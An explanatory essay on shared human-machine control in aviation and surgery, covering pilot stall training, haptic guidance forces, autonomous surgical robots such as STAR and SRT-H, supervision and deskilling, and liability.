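Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) compared how airline pilots recovered from stalls with and without warning, in a moving simulator that modelled flight beyond the stall. Pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them. In another experiment, 18 Boeing 747 pilots handled emergencies well when they occurred as in training, but much less consistently when they occurred unexpectedly.

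A Dutch team then tested whether less predictable practice helps. In its 2018 study, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft for about half an hour. Half repeated each failure several times and knew in advance what it would be. The others practised the same kinds of failure in mixed order, with different winds and timing, and often had to work out what had gone wrong.

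All the pilots then faced a new combination of engine and rudder trouble. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four in the second group lost control in the air. Three had reacted to losing control of the roll by adding power, which made it worse because the engines were producing uneven thrust.

This is a large difference for a few minutes of extra thinking during practice. But the test used principles that both groups had just practised, and it came straight after the training, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last. In a separate test, the airspeed display slowly drifted below the true speed, a fault unrelated to the practice. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the other group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

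That second result matters for Air France 447 because the accident began with a false airspeed reading. Varied practice seems to help pilots understand a particular problem well enough to recognise it in another form, but there is less reason to think it makes them better at handling surprises in general. Airlines should therefore vary the dangerous failures they already teach, including the loss of airspeed readings at high altitude with a screen full of misleading messages, instead of adding a few surprises for their own sake.

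### Whether the reforms have reduced accidents

Loss of control in flight was the most common cause of fatal accidents in commercial aviation when the Delft thesis *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training* appeared, and such accidents have continued. In January 2023 an airliner stalled in Nepal after a pilot moved the wrong levers and both propellers stopped producing thrust, killing 72 people. In August 2024 another stalled in icing conditions in Brazil, killing 62.

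The two deadliest airline accidents of 2025 had other causes. In Washington, an airliner and an army helicopter collided. In Ahmedabad, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed after the fuel supply to both engines was cut off just after take-off. Upset training would have helped little in either case, so neither accident is evidence for or against it.

Even a complete count for 2025 and 2026 would be weak evidence of whether the reforms worked, because these accidents are so rare. If the training had no effect and airlines worldwide continued to average one fatal loss-of-control accident a year, there would still be about a 14% chance of two years without any. Aircraft have also changed at the same time as training. Airlines replaced the type of pitot probe that iced up on Air France 447, and if MCAS never causes another crash, its redesign will be the main reason.

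The better evidence that the training helps comes from simulator tests, mostly done within hours of practice. Airlines could find out more by giving some crews varied stall training and others the standard course, then surprising both groups with a simulated high-altitude stall six months later. They could also use flight-recorder data to check how crews respond to real stall warnings, which are far more common than crashes.

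## Guidance forces at the surgeon's and the pilot's controls

A surgeon at a console may steer an instrument too close to a nerve, or a pilot may pull an airliner towards a stall. A computer that detects this can sound an alarm and leave the correction to the person, or it can take over the movement. It can also push on the hand controller or the stick, and the person can yield or push back. Pushing on the controls in this way is a form of shared control, between pure teleoperation and autonomy.

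The computer generates a guidance force from a stored plan or limit, so the surgeon may feel a push even when the instrument is touching nothing. The force feedback on da Vinci 5 only conveys contact with tissue.

### Virtual fixtures

A virtual fixture uses motors and software to keep the operator's hand from straying, as a ruler does for someone drawing a straight line. A guiding fixture pulls the hand towards a planned path, such as the line of a cut. A forbidding fixture lets the hand move freely until the instrument reaches a boundary, then resists any movement beyond it.

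The simplest rule for both is that of a spring:

F = k · d

The guidance force is F = kd, where k is the stiffness and d is the distance from the path or past the boundary. At a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon who strays 4 mm from the path feels a pull of 2 newtons back towards it. She feels the same force 4 mm past a boundary, but no guidance force 4 mm short of it.

The boundary's stiffness determines how easily the surgeon can overrule the computer. If she pushes with 10 newtons against a boundary of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, she gets 20 mm past it, so the boundary is little more than a warning. At 10 newtons per millimetre she gets 1 mm past it, and the boundary feels almost like a wall. Designers often add damping, a force that opposes speed, so that the spring does not push the hand past the path.

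### A robot that guides the cutter and one that mills alone

In a partial knee replacement, the surgeon replaces one side of a worn joint and has to cut the bone so that the implant sits at the planned angle. With the Acrobot, short for Active Constraint Robot, the surgeon still made the cut, but the robot kept the cutter inside a planned volume. The Engineer's *Robot knee surgery more accurate* explains that the robot reacted to the surgeon's actions and restricted the motion.

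Cobb, Henckel and colleagues (2006), in *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement*, randomly assigned 27 patients with 28 worn knees to the Acrobot or conventional surgery. They used CT scans to measure the angle between the thigh and shin bones, seen from the front. All 13 knees in the robot group were within 2 degrees of the plan, compared with six of the 15 in the conventional group. If the robot had made no difference, a gap that large would arise in fewer than one trial in 1,000. The robotic operations took about ten minutes longer, according to *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*, and the surgeons noted no adverse effects.

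A knee may still function poorly even when a scan shows the implant at a good angle. Patients with more accurate implants tended to have better function at six weeks and three months, but the trial was too small to establish this. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the robot. Later evidence is broadly favourable. *Robotic Assisted Versus Manual Unicompartmental Knee Arthroplasty* (Kanakala, Sugand and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies of 68,196 partial knee replacements and found that the odds of a complication were about a third lower with a robot. The confidence interval only just excludes no difference, and the review was not limited to randomised trials, so differences between surgeons or hospitals may explain some of the benefit.

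With ROBODOC, an earlier robot for hip replacement, the surgeon planned the position of the implant on a computer, and the robot milled a cavity for it in the thigh bone by itself. *Evidence for robots* (Shenoy and Nathwani, 2017) describes a German trial by Honl and colleagues with 154 patients. The robot failed in 13 of 74 operations, and the surgeons finished those by hand. When it worked, the implants were better aligned and the patients' legs were closer to equal in length. But 18% of the robotic group later dislocated the new hip, compared with 4% of the manual group, according to *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*. Eight of 61 patients in the robotic group needed another operation because of repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp, compared with none of the 78 in the manual group.

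Damage to the hip muscles may explain the dislocations better than poor milling does. Shenoy and Nathwani report weak hip muscles after operations with another milling robot, CASPAR. But in a separate series of ROBODOC operations, the milling caused some of the damage, including a defect cut into the top of the thigh bone.

These trials cannot show that guidance is safer than autonomous milling, because they involved different joints. Autonomous robots can also be accurate. Another team used one for 25 total knee replacements and got every one within 1 degree of its target, but stopped using it because it was slow, complicated and expensive. The Acrobot and ROBODOC differ more clearly in how much of the surgeon's work they replaced. The Acrobot replaced the skill of stopping at the right edge, while ROBODOC replaced the whole hand-eye task of shaping the cavity, although surgeons still had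 to do that task themselves in about one operation in six.

Both robots were for bone surgery, not console surgery. Bone is rigid and a surgeon can hold it still, so a boundary planned on a scan applies during the operation. Soft tissue moves when the surgeon pulls or cuts it, and the boundary would have to move with it. Experiments with guidance on teleoperated instruments have therefore mostly used simple virtual tasks. In *Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification* (2023), Oquendo, Coad and colleagues had novices at a da Vinci research console steer a ring along a curved virtual wire. While guidance was on, the novices who received it did better than the other groups on every measure of speed and accuracy, on all four training days.

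This kind of help can make people feel less in control. In *Auditory Feedback for Enhanced Sense of Agency in Shared Control*, operators' sense of controlling a virtual gripper weakened as the computer controlled more of its movement.

### Cues a pilot can feel

Devices such as the stick shaker have warned pilots through the controls for decades. A stick pusher, as on the F-104 Starfighter, goes further by pushing the stick forward to lower the nose. In Airbus airliners, the sidestick is connected to a computer instead of to the control surfaces, and it feels the same whether or not the computer is limiting the pilot's commands. The crew of Air France 447 therefore could not feel through the stick that they had lost their stall protection.

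*Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of restoring this information in simulators that behaved like an Airbus A320. The first design combined vibrations with changes in the stick's stiffness and resting position. Eleven Airbus pilots saw potential in it, but their performance, safety margins and workload did not change significantly. The second used only a lopsided vibration to indicate which way to move the stick. It did not help private pilots the first time they needed it.

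The third design was a pair of virtual fixtures. The stick became stiffer in the direction that would bring the aircraft closer to its limits, and its resting position moved towards the input that would bring the aircraft back. *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) compared three groups of 12 private pilots, one with this guidance, one with the vibration and one with no cues. Each pilot made eight flights through windshear, a sudden change of wind that here drove the aircraft towards the ground, and had to fly close to a stall to escape. The cues were on for the first four flights only.

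On the first flight, the pilots with guidance lost an average of 316 metres of altitude, compared with 400 for the vibration group and 394 for the group without cues. Results varied so much within each group that this difference could be due to chance. The guidance group spent significantly less time beyond the stall angle than the vibration group. It also spent less time there than the group without cues, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.10). The only crash involved a pilot without cues, who held the stick back for more than 50 seconds while the stall warnings continued.

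### The horse and the rider

*The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) proposed the horse as a model for automated vehicles. A horse avoids trees without instructions, so its rider can look at a map while still feeling through the reins and saddle what the horse is doing. The horse picks the path on a loose rein, and the rider controls it closely on a tight one. In an aircraft built this way, the stick would move as the automation steered, and the pilot could take closer control by gripping it more tightly. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits, since riding takes a lot of training and riders have to stay alert.

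NASA built a system on this idea. The pilot points the aircraft at a section of the route and pulls a trigger on the stick. The automation then flies that section, moving the stick as it goes, and hands control back at the end. In *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, Schutte, Goodrich and Williams compared the system with manual flying and full automation, using 24 private pilots and a desktop simulator. On one flight they switched the automation off without an alert. Pilots took 26 seconds on average to notice with the new system and 117 seconds with full automation.

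That comparison rests on only 16 flights, and the times with full automation varied widely. It also does not isolate the effect of feeling the stick move. Pilots using the new system had to make each turn themselves, so they discovered the failure when the automation would not re-engage. Those with full automation had to notice that the aircraft was flying in circles. Being regularly involved in the flying may have helped more than feeling the stick move. The pilots also found the new system less mentally demanding than manual flying, and 16 of the 24 preferred it overall when they had other tasks to do. They scored only slightly better on a test of situation awareness with the new system than with full automation, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

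Flemisch and Baltzer (2022), in *Are Rider-Horse or Centaurs intelligent Human Systems Integration*, later contrasted a rider, who can get off the horse and walk, with a centaur, whose human half cannot leave the horse half. They call a partnership reversible if the person can still do the task without the machine.

### When the guidance stops

The guidance hypothesis in psychology predicts that people who practise with a lot of help come to depend on it. If a spring keeps returning a trainee's hand to the path, she has little reason to notice her own errors or learn how to correct them.

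Oquendo and colleagues recruited 40 novices to test this with their ring and wire, and 38 finished. One group trained with guidance, a second with no added force, and a third with error amplification, which reverses the spring so that it pushes a hand 4 mm off the path further away with a force of 2 newtons. On the fifth day everyone worked without added forces.

The guidance group, which had performed best throughout training, came last. Its combined score, which multiplies time by error so that neither rushing nor moving very slowly gives an advantage, was significantly worse than that of the group without forces. The researchers used only the last five of that day's 20 attempts, so the guided trainees had 15 attempts to readjust first. The error-amplification group had the best average score, but its lead was not significant.

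Still, trainees' improvement since the first day did not differ significantly between the groups on any measure, so the final gap may partly reflect who was in each group. Among the guided trainees, those who started with poor combined scores finished ahead of those who started with good ones. Guidance may help a beginner find the right movement but hold back someone who can already make it.

If so, the help should fade as the trainee improves. Enayati and colleagues had tried this on a similar task, with guidance that adapted to the trainee's performance. Their trainees finished faster than unassisted ones but otherwise performed about the same. Coad and colleagues, using a simpler flat path, found that error amplification gave trainees an early lead that disappeared by the end.

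The flight experiments are no more conclusive. When the guidance stopped, the pilots who had relied on it flew less consistently, and on the last flight three of them triggered a stall warning, compared with one in each of the other groups. None of these differences was significant, so *Flying by Feeling* goes too far in concluding that guidance created dependence. The vibration group maintained its performance when the cues stopped. It was also losing significantly less height by the fourth flight, while the group without cues took until the eighth to improve significantly, but this comparison does not directly test which group learned faster.

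*Design and Evaluation of a Haptic Aid for Training* reports another null result. Sixteen novices learned the flare, in which the pilot raises the nose just before touchdown. Some felt pulses in the stick when they flared too late or pulled too hard. Once the pulses were off, this group flew the manoeuvre no better than the others.

The source of the force may matter more than the amount. In *Towards functional robotic training*, 40 healthy people learned to balance a virtual pendulum with a robotic arm support. They learned better when they could feel the pendulum's forces, which were part of the task, and worse when the robot did some of the work by carrying the weight of their arms.

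Researchers often measure only how well people perform with the guidance switched on. Shenoy and Nathwani describe an experiment in which 16 inexperienced surgeons fitted partial knee implants to dry bones, and those who used a constraining robot placed the implants more accurately than those who didn't. This result shows the robot enhanced their performance that day, but not whether they could have been as accurate with ordinary instruments. Switching the guidance off for a few attempts in every session would reveal dependence early and give trainees some of the unaided practice they need.

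### Who should have the final say

The argument for letting the operator overpower the guidance is that the computer may be wrong. If it misjudges a bone's position by 3 mm, a stiff fixture will hold the surgeon to the wrong cut. MCAS pushed against its pilots' corrections because of a single false sensor reading. A limit that is sensible in general can also be harmful at a particular moment. Altunkaya, Erol and colleagues (2024) warn in *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection* that protection through the stick may significantly affect an aircraft's agility, which a pilot might need to avoid a collision.

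People also make mistakes, especially when something surprises them. The pilot of Air France 447 held the nose up in a stall, as did the pilot who crashed in the windshear experiment. A gentle push on the stick might not have changed either pilot's mind. A bone cutter can slip faster than a surgeon can respond to a warning, so only a stiff boundary would stop it in time.

Van Baelen and colleagues capped the force needed to move the stick, to try to ensure that pilots could always override the guidance. Moving their stick fully back normally took a torque of about 10 newton-metres, and the cap was 11.6. With the stiffness doubled, a pilot would reach the cap at about 9 of the stick's 16 degrees of travel, and pulling farther would feel no heavier. One pilot held the stick in this range, possibly without realising how far he was pulling, and could no longer feel changes in the guidance. The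 researchers suggest letting the force keep rising slightly instead of levelling off. Pilots may also not know why the stick is pushing, so de Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues, in *Supplementing Haptic Feedback in Flight Envelope Protection Through Visual Display Indications*, designed symbols to explain it.

Whether the operator or the machine has final control should depend on which has better information and on what happens if the machine wrongly blocks a movement. A stiff boundary makes sense for a bone cutter, because the surgeon can usually stop, check the computer's map against the bone and switch the boundary off if it is wrong. A pilot close to the ground cannot stop to check, so a deliberate hard pull on the stick should override the guidance force. That pull should feel different enough from normal flying that the pilot cannot make it by accident.

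## Robots that carry out surgical steps on their own

When a surgeon operates from a console, the robot measures her hand movements and the camera films the result. Engineers can store both as a record of what she saw and how she responded. A computer can learn from thousands of these records which movement usually follows which picture, and then move the instruments without her. Engineers call this imitation learning. It confirms Minsky's expectation that good remote-controlled hands would also make good robots.

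Researchers have seldom been able to train robots on recordings of surgeons treating patients. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) explains that regulations and robot manufacturers often restrict access to movement data from hospitals. The da Vinci's imprecise joint sensors also make the data less accurate. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, got around the imprecision by training the robot to predict each movement relative to the instrument's current position instead of a fixed point in space. An instruction to go 2 mm to the left still works if the robot is slightly wrong about where it is. The robot learned to lift tissue, handle a needle and tie a knot, and the team suggested that stored hospital recordings might be good enough to train robots.

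### STAR's stitches

Earlier robots followed rules that engineers had written. The best known is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), from Johns Hopkins University. In 2022 Saeidi and colleagues reported that STAR had rejoined the cut small intestines of four pigs by keyhole surgery, and they monitored the animals for a week afterward. The robot generated several stitching plans, the operator chose one, and the robot sewed, which matches Level 3 on the scale of autonomy.

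The team also compared STAR with expert surgeons who used hand-held instruments or a da Vinci, mainly on artificial bowel. STAR spaced its stitches more evenly and needed fewer needle corrections. Evenly spaced stitches matter because a gap can leak, but four pigs are far too few to show that a robot's joins leak less often than a surgeon's.

STAR also needed a lot of preparation. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, it used an endoscope that combined 3D imaging with near-infrared light to track markers on the tissue. A robot like this does well at a task its designers have fully described, and sewing around a tube is easier to describe than most other surgical tasks.

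### How SRT-H works

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used imitation learning for a longer task. Their robot, a research version of the da Vinci, clips and cuts the two tubes that connect a gallbladder to the body. These are usually the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the artery. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then puts three clips on each tube and cuts it, returning the instrument to its starting position after every clip and cut. The grasp counts as one task and each tube takes eight, for a total of 17.

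Two neural networks share the work:

1. Every three seconds, the first network takes the five latest endoscope images and predicts the next step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube".
2. It also predicts whether something has gone wrong. If so, it chooses one of 18 kinds of correction, such as "move right arm to the right".
3. The second network receives either the step or the correction, along with images from the endoscope and two small cameras on the instruments. It turns these into about two seconds of movement.

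The corrections matter because errors accumulate over a long operation. If a robot succeeds at each task 95% of the time, it will complete all 17 in 42% of operations. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten failures, its success rate per task rises to 99.5%, and it will complete all 17 in 92% of operations.

To teach the robot to recover from mistakes, the people recording the training data deliberately put an instrument in the wrong place and then showed how to correct it. In one of the recovery videos on the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier approaches both tubes at once, and the first network redirects it to a single tube.

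In tests, the first network chose the right step 97% of the time and correctly detected whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It chose the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction probably does little harm while the clip applier is still open, since the network chooses again three seconds later.

### Whose skill the robot copied

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that SRT-H's training data came from two research assistants with no clinical role, whom a surgical resident had trained. They recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in total. One of them made 94% of the recordings, so the robot learned mostly from one person. News reports, including Nordqvist's, wrongly describe SRT-H as having learned from surgeons.

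The average demonstration lasted about four seconds. To get hundreds of demonstrations from each gallbladder, the assistants used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors just before cutting, then repeated the movement. They applied a locking clip or made a cut only on the last attempt.

If research assistants can learn to clip and cut well enough to teach a robot, the hand movements are probably not the scarcest part of a surgeon's skill. Deciding which tube to clip takes more judgement, and people did most of that work before the robot started by separating the tubes from the surrounding tissue until both were clearly visible. They also excluded about 10% of the tissues obtained for training, for reasons such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. Surgeons can seriously injure a patient by mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct. Researchers have not shown that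 SRT-H can avoid this mistake when the anatomy is unclear.

### Eight gallbladders

The robot completed all 17 tasks on eight gallbladders not used in its training. People still loaded the clips and swapped the clip applier for scissors, but nobody corrected the robot's movements. The result is encouraging, but a robot that fails on 30% of gallbladders would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding on all eight.

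The team also compared the robot with one expert surgeon, using instruments altered so they did not clip or cut. The robot's movements were shorter and smoother, but it took nearly 41% longer. Axel Krieger, who leads the Johns Hopkins group, told Science Friday that the team had run it slowly so that someone could intervene. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how fast the robot could be and, because it included only one surgeon, of how surgeons in general perform.

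All the gallbladders came from dead pigs, so nothing bled or moved with breathing. The robot could still operate when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, but dye does not keep flowing as blood does from a cut artery. The cameras on the instruments were too bulky to fit through keyhole incisions, according to ZME Science. Krieger told Medical Design Briefs that the next step was to operate on live animals.

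### Live rabbits and hand-held instruments

A Korean team has since trained a robot on demonstrations recorded without a console and tested it on live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) clipped a small sensor unit to ordinary hand-held keyhole instruments to record how far each instrument went in, how it tilted and turned, and how wide its jaws opened. They made 849 usable recordings of appendix removal in four live rabbits, then had a two-armed robot try the operation on four others, where it succeeded in three.

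Timing was one of the main difficulties. Depth readings from an early version of the sensor arrived about a third of a second late, so the computer paired the surgeon's movements with the wrong pictures. In simulation, a robot lifted the appendix in 81% of attempts when trained on recordings corrected for such delays, compared with 19% when trained on uncorrected recordings.

The robot had learned a surgeon's movements, but a supervising surgeon pressed a key to start each phase, such as grasping or cutting. Software was supposed to recognise the phase from the video, but it failed with the endoscope used in the live operations. The robot also needed an operator's permission to switch on the cutting current.

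The sensor could provide much more training data. Yee and colleagues cite an American sample from 2012 to 2019 in which surgeons did about three quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations with hand-held instruments, whose movements nobody recorded.

### Learning from video

Surgical videos are far more plentiful than data on how the instruments moved. Chen and colleagues estimate the movements in a video by fitting a computer model of the instrument to each frame. The estimates are rough, with an average error of 6.3 mm for a needle driver and 9.5 mm for scissors, so they combined the videos with accurate recordings of a robot working on artificial tissue. The robot could learn precise movement from the recordings and the varied appearance of tissue from the videos. It did substantially better on animal tissue than a robot trained on the recordings alone.

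However, the videos for one of the two tasks, cutting a gallbladder's tubes, came from the pig recordings used for SRT-H, without their movement data. That experiment therefore does not show whether a robot can learn the task from videos of patients.

Another approach uses a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will show next. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained one on surgical video without movement data, then taught it to control instruments with a smaller set of labelled demonstrations. On four simulated tasks, the video training raised the average success rate from 63.5% to 77.8% without extra labelled demonstrations, which are expensive to collect.

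World models can also be used to test surgical robots. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) generates video of what would happen if a robot carried out the movements it chose, including clipping a gallbladder's tubes. Sometimes the generated scene breaks the laws of physics, and the researchers count the attempt as a failure if this affects the outcome. A robot can do well in such a test and still fail on real tissue that behaves differently. Flight simulators have the same limitation outside their validated range.

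### Cutting out a kidney tumour

Removing a kidney tumour is harder to automate than clipping a tube because the surgeon cannot see the most important boundary, the edge of the tumour. She wants to remove a layer of healthy tissue along with the tumour, but the kidney changes shape as she cuts and no longer matches the scan she used to plan the operation.

Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, trained a network on simulated cutting of one particular kidney to estimate the tumour's location from the visible surface. The robot cuts, pulls the tumour aside with a suction gripper, photographs the surface again and makes a new plan. A person checks each plan before the robot carries it out.

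The team tested the system on eight soft gel kidneys modelled on patients' scans. The robot made 77 cuts and removed every tumour without cutting into it. It aimed for a margin of 6 mm and missed that target by an average of 1.6 mm.

The robot's accuracy is impressive, but eight clean results out of eight is weak evidence that it is safer than a surgeon. Kilmer and colleagues cite a rate of 5.5% for operations that leave tumour cells at the cut edge, and at that rate a surgeon would have about a 64% chance of eight clean results in a row. The test imitated open surgery, with the kidney already exposed, and did not include clamping the artery or repairing the kidney afterwards.

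### Copilots and camera holders

Some designers want the robot to stay an assistant. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) proposes, but does not test, a "copilot" at Levels 2 and 3. The surgeon chooses a task, such as pulling a flap of tissue taut. The robot works out how each instrument should move and makes the movements while watching the tissue, and the surgeon can override it at any moment. Wang, Bai and Ren do not want to move on to Levels 4 and 5.

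Researchers have mostly experimented with a simpler kind of help, moving the camera. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of autonomous assistants, about 70% of them on camera guidance. Surgeons often reported a lower workload. None of the studies involved patients, and most used artificial models.

*Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (October 2026) describes a robot that moves the camera when the surgeon asks for a view in words. Its results on an artificial model were uneven. It succeeded in all ten attempts at focusing on a spot and all ten at giving an overview, but levelled the horizon in only five of ten. It followed an instrument's tip in eight of ten attempts, taking 35 seconds on average, compared with 13 for a person.

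### What robots already do in patients

Robots have cut patients' tissue without a person operating the controls since 1991, when PROBOT began removing tissue from enlarged prostates. ROBODOC milled thigh bones soon afterwards. AquaBeam, a current example, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon outlines the area on an ultrasound image, then watches as the machine moves the jet along that plan. These robots follow a plan fixed in advance, on a part of the body that stays fairly still.

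Robots trained by machine learning to handle soft tissue have not been used on patients. Nordqvist cites a May 2026 review in Nature Reviews Urology, which found that the most advanced demonstrations had been done only on animals and on tissue outside the body.

The best count of cleared robots, in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), covers 49 that the American regulator cleared between 2015 and 2023. Lee and colleagues put 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, instead puts most commercial robots at Level 0. They differ mostly in labels, because Lee and colleagues start their scale at Level 1 and include teleoperated robots there. Either way, surgeons still control the movements of most robots in use.

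### What a supervisor would have to do

A supervisor watching the robot with a finger on a stop button can prevent harm only if she recognises a mistake and reacts in time. The controller in the rabbit experiment limited the instruments to 50 mm per second. At that speed, a tip would travel 50 mm if a surgeon took one second to respond. At 5 mm per second it would travel 5 mm, which is safer but makes the operation longer and duller to watch. Bainbridge's doubts about human vigilance apply here too.

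It would be better for the robot to ask for approval before each step that is hard to undo. For SRT-H, those steps would be six clips and two cuts. Before each cut, the robot would stop with the scissors around the tube, and the surgeon would check the anatomy before letting them close. SRT-H's instructions in words would help her follow the plan, but she would still have to judge from the tissue whether an instruction such as "cut left tube" is correct.

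A surgeon may not check the robot's proposal carefully if it has been right the last 200 times. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. The danger is greatest when the output is wrong but plausible. A hospital could test for this bias on a simulator by occasionally having the robot propose the wrong tube.

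The kidney robot is harder to supervise because the surgeon cannot see the tumour's hidden edge any better than the robot can. She can check that its plan looks sensible on the screen, but if the robot cuts into the tumour, she may not find out until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later. Kilmer and colleagues say that repeated ultrasound is often impractical during the deep cuts. Without an independent measurement, her approval adds little protection against an error in the robot's map.

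If the surgeon has to take over, a console gives her an advantage that Bainbridge's plant operators lacked. She can continue from the point where the robot stopped, using the same instruments through the same incisions. But she needs to be good at the console as well as at open surgery, and she will have had less practice at the console because the robot does some of the steps.

### The steps on which surgeons learn

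Nordqvist points out that routine steps may be the first that robots take over, and that surgeons traditionally build their confidence on them. Engineers want steps that are common, similar from one patient to the next and easy to judge as right or wrong, because these provide many examples and few surprises. Teachers look for the same qualities when choosing a resident's first task, so both tend to choose the same steps. Residents already get less practice at robotic operations than at open ones, and automation could reduce that practice further.

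The cases left to surgeons would probably also be harder. Suppose a surgeon does the clipping in 100 gallbladder operations a year, and a robot takes over the 90 with ordinary anatomy. She would do only the ten difficult ones, with a tenth of her former practice. A resident in the same hospital would have no easy cases to start on. Nobody knows what share of patients a robot would hand back to surgeons, but designers are likely to leave them the unusual cases, as Kim and colleagues did when they excluded unusual anatomy from the training data.

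Residents can learn the basic movements of the routine steps on simulators, but simulators are worst at reproducing bleeding and variable tissue, which a surgeon has to handle when the robot can't continue.

Robots should also start with tasks that teach little. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* calls camera control and exposure natural places to begin because they relieve surgeons of a burden without displacing their judgement. That is true for surgeons, but junior trainees learn by holding the camera or the tissue, and a robot that does this well removes another reason to have them at the operating table.

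Hansen and colleagues suggest that their recordings of mistakes and recoveries could also support a teaching system that warns a trainee of an error and suggests a small correction. The trainee would still get practice, as long as they make the movement themselves.

The strongest reply to concerns about surgeons losing skills is that some skills may not be worth keeping. If a robot placed clips more safely than surgeons and could always stop without harm, patients would gain from letting it do so, even if fewer surgeons could place them well. Today's robots are far from being able to stop safely every time, because a half-finished operation cannot be left. Until they can, hospitals would do better to set aside some ordinary cases for residents to do from start to finish. Those patients would face more risk if the robot is safer, and they would have to know this and agree.

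### Colonoscopists without their AI

No one has measured what autonomous surgery does to surgeons' skill, because patients do not yet receive it. The nearest clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems take over part of the search by marking suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still makes every movement.

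In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

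| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The obvious explanation is that doctors had come to rely on the AI and looked less carefully without it.

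The study did not randomise patients between the two periods, however, so something else may have changed. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The last row of the table shows that doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although AI should help them find more. A general change in patients or workload would lower both later rates, whereas lost skill alone would not obviously lower the rate with AI.

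Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have concentrated less on days when no marker was going to appear, a habit they could reverse quickly. The study is a good reason to monitor unaided performance wherever hospitals introduce AI, but it does not prove deskilling. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how both groups perform without it.

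The result still matters for surgery because it suggests that the ability to notice what is happening may have suffered, and a surgeon who supervises a robot would depend on that ability more than on manual skill.

### Who is liable and who can take over

When a surgeon cuts the wrong duct herself, a court usually examines her conduct first. Responsibility is less clear when a robot makes the cut after she has approved it. Hashimoto and colleagues, writing for SAGES, an American society of keyhole surgeons, hold that surgeons remain the final decision-makers. Developers may also be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn of a risk, and hospitals for introducing or overseeing a system negligently.

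Other writers in 2026 also expect responsibility to be shared. *Artificial Intelligence in Head and Neck Surgical Oncology* finds no consensus on liability but suggests that liability may shift towards developers and hospitals as systems become more independent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes focus groups in which 18 European and American surgeons accepted that they remain responsible when they use AI but were unsure about the manufacturer's share. It also cites a survey in which both doctors and the American public most often blamed the clinician.

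Courts ask whether a surgeon acted reasonably, and *Surgery is Thinking* argues that AI may also change what counts as reasonable. If it becomes normal to use software that identifies the bile duct, a surgeon who injures the duct without using the software may be negligent. Making a mistake by following the software may also be negligent.

It would be unfair to hold a surgeon fully liable for a movement she had no time to stop. If she had a real chance to inspect the anatomy before approving a cut, it is reasonable to hold her responsible for approving it and the developer responsible for whether the robot cut where she approved. Courts would need evidence to determine whether the surgeon or the robot erred. *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* predicts that distinguishing human error from device malfunction will become a central problem for judges. A robot that learns from recordings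 can also keep them, so regulators could require it to store the video, its planned step, the surgeon's approval and the movement it made.

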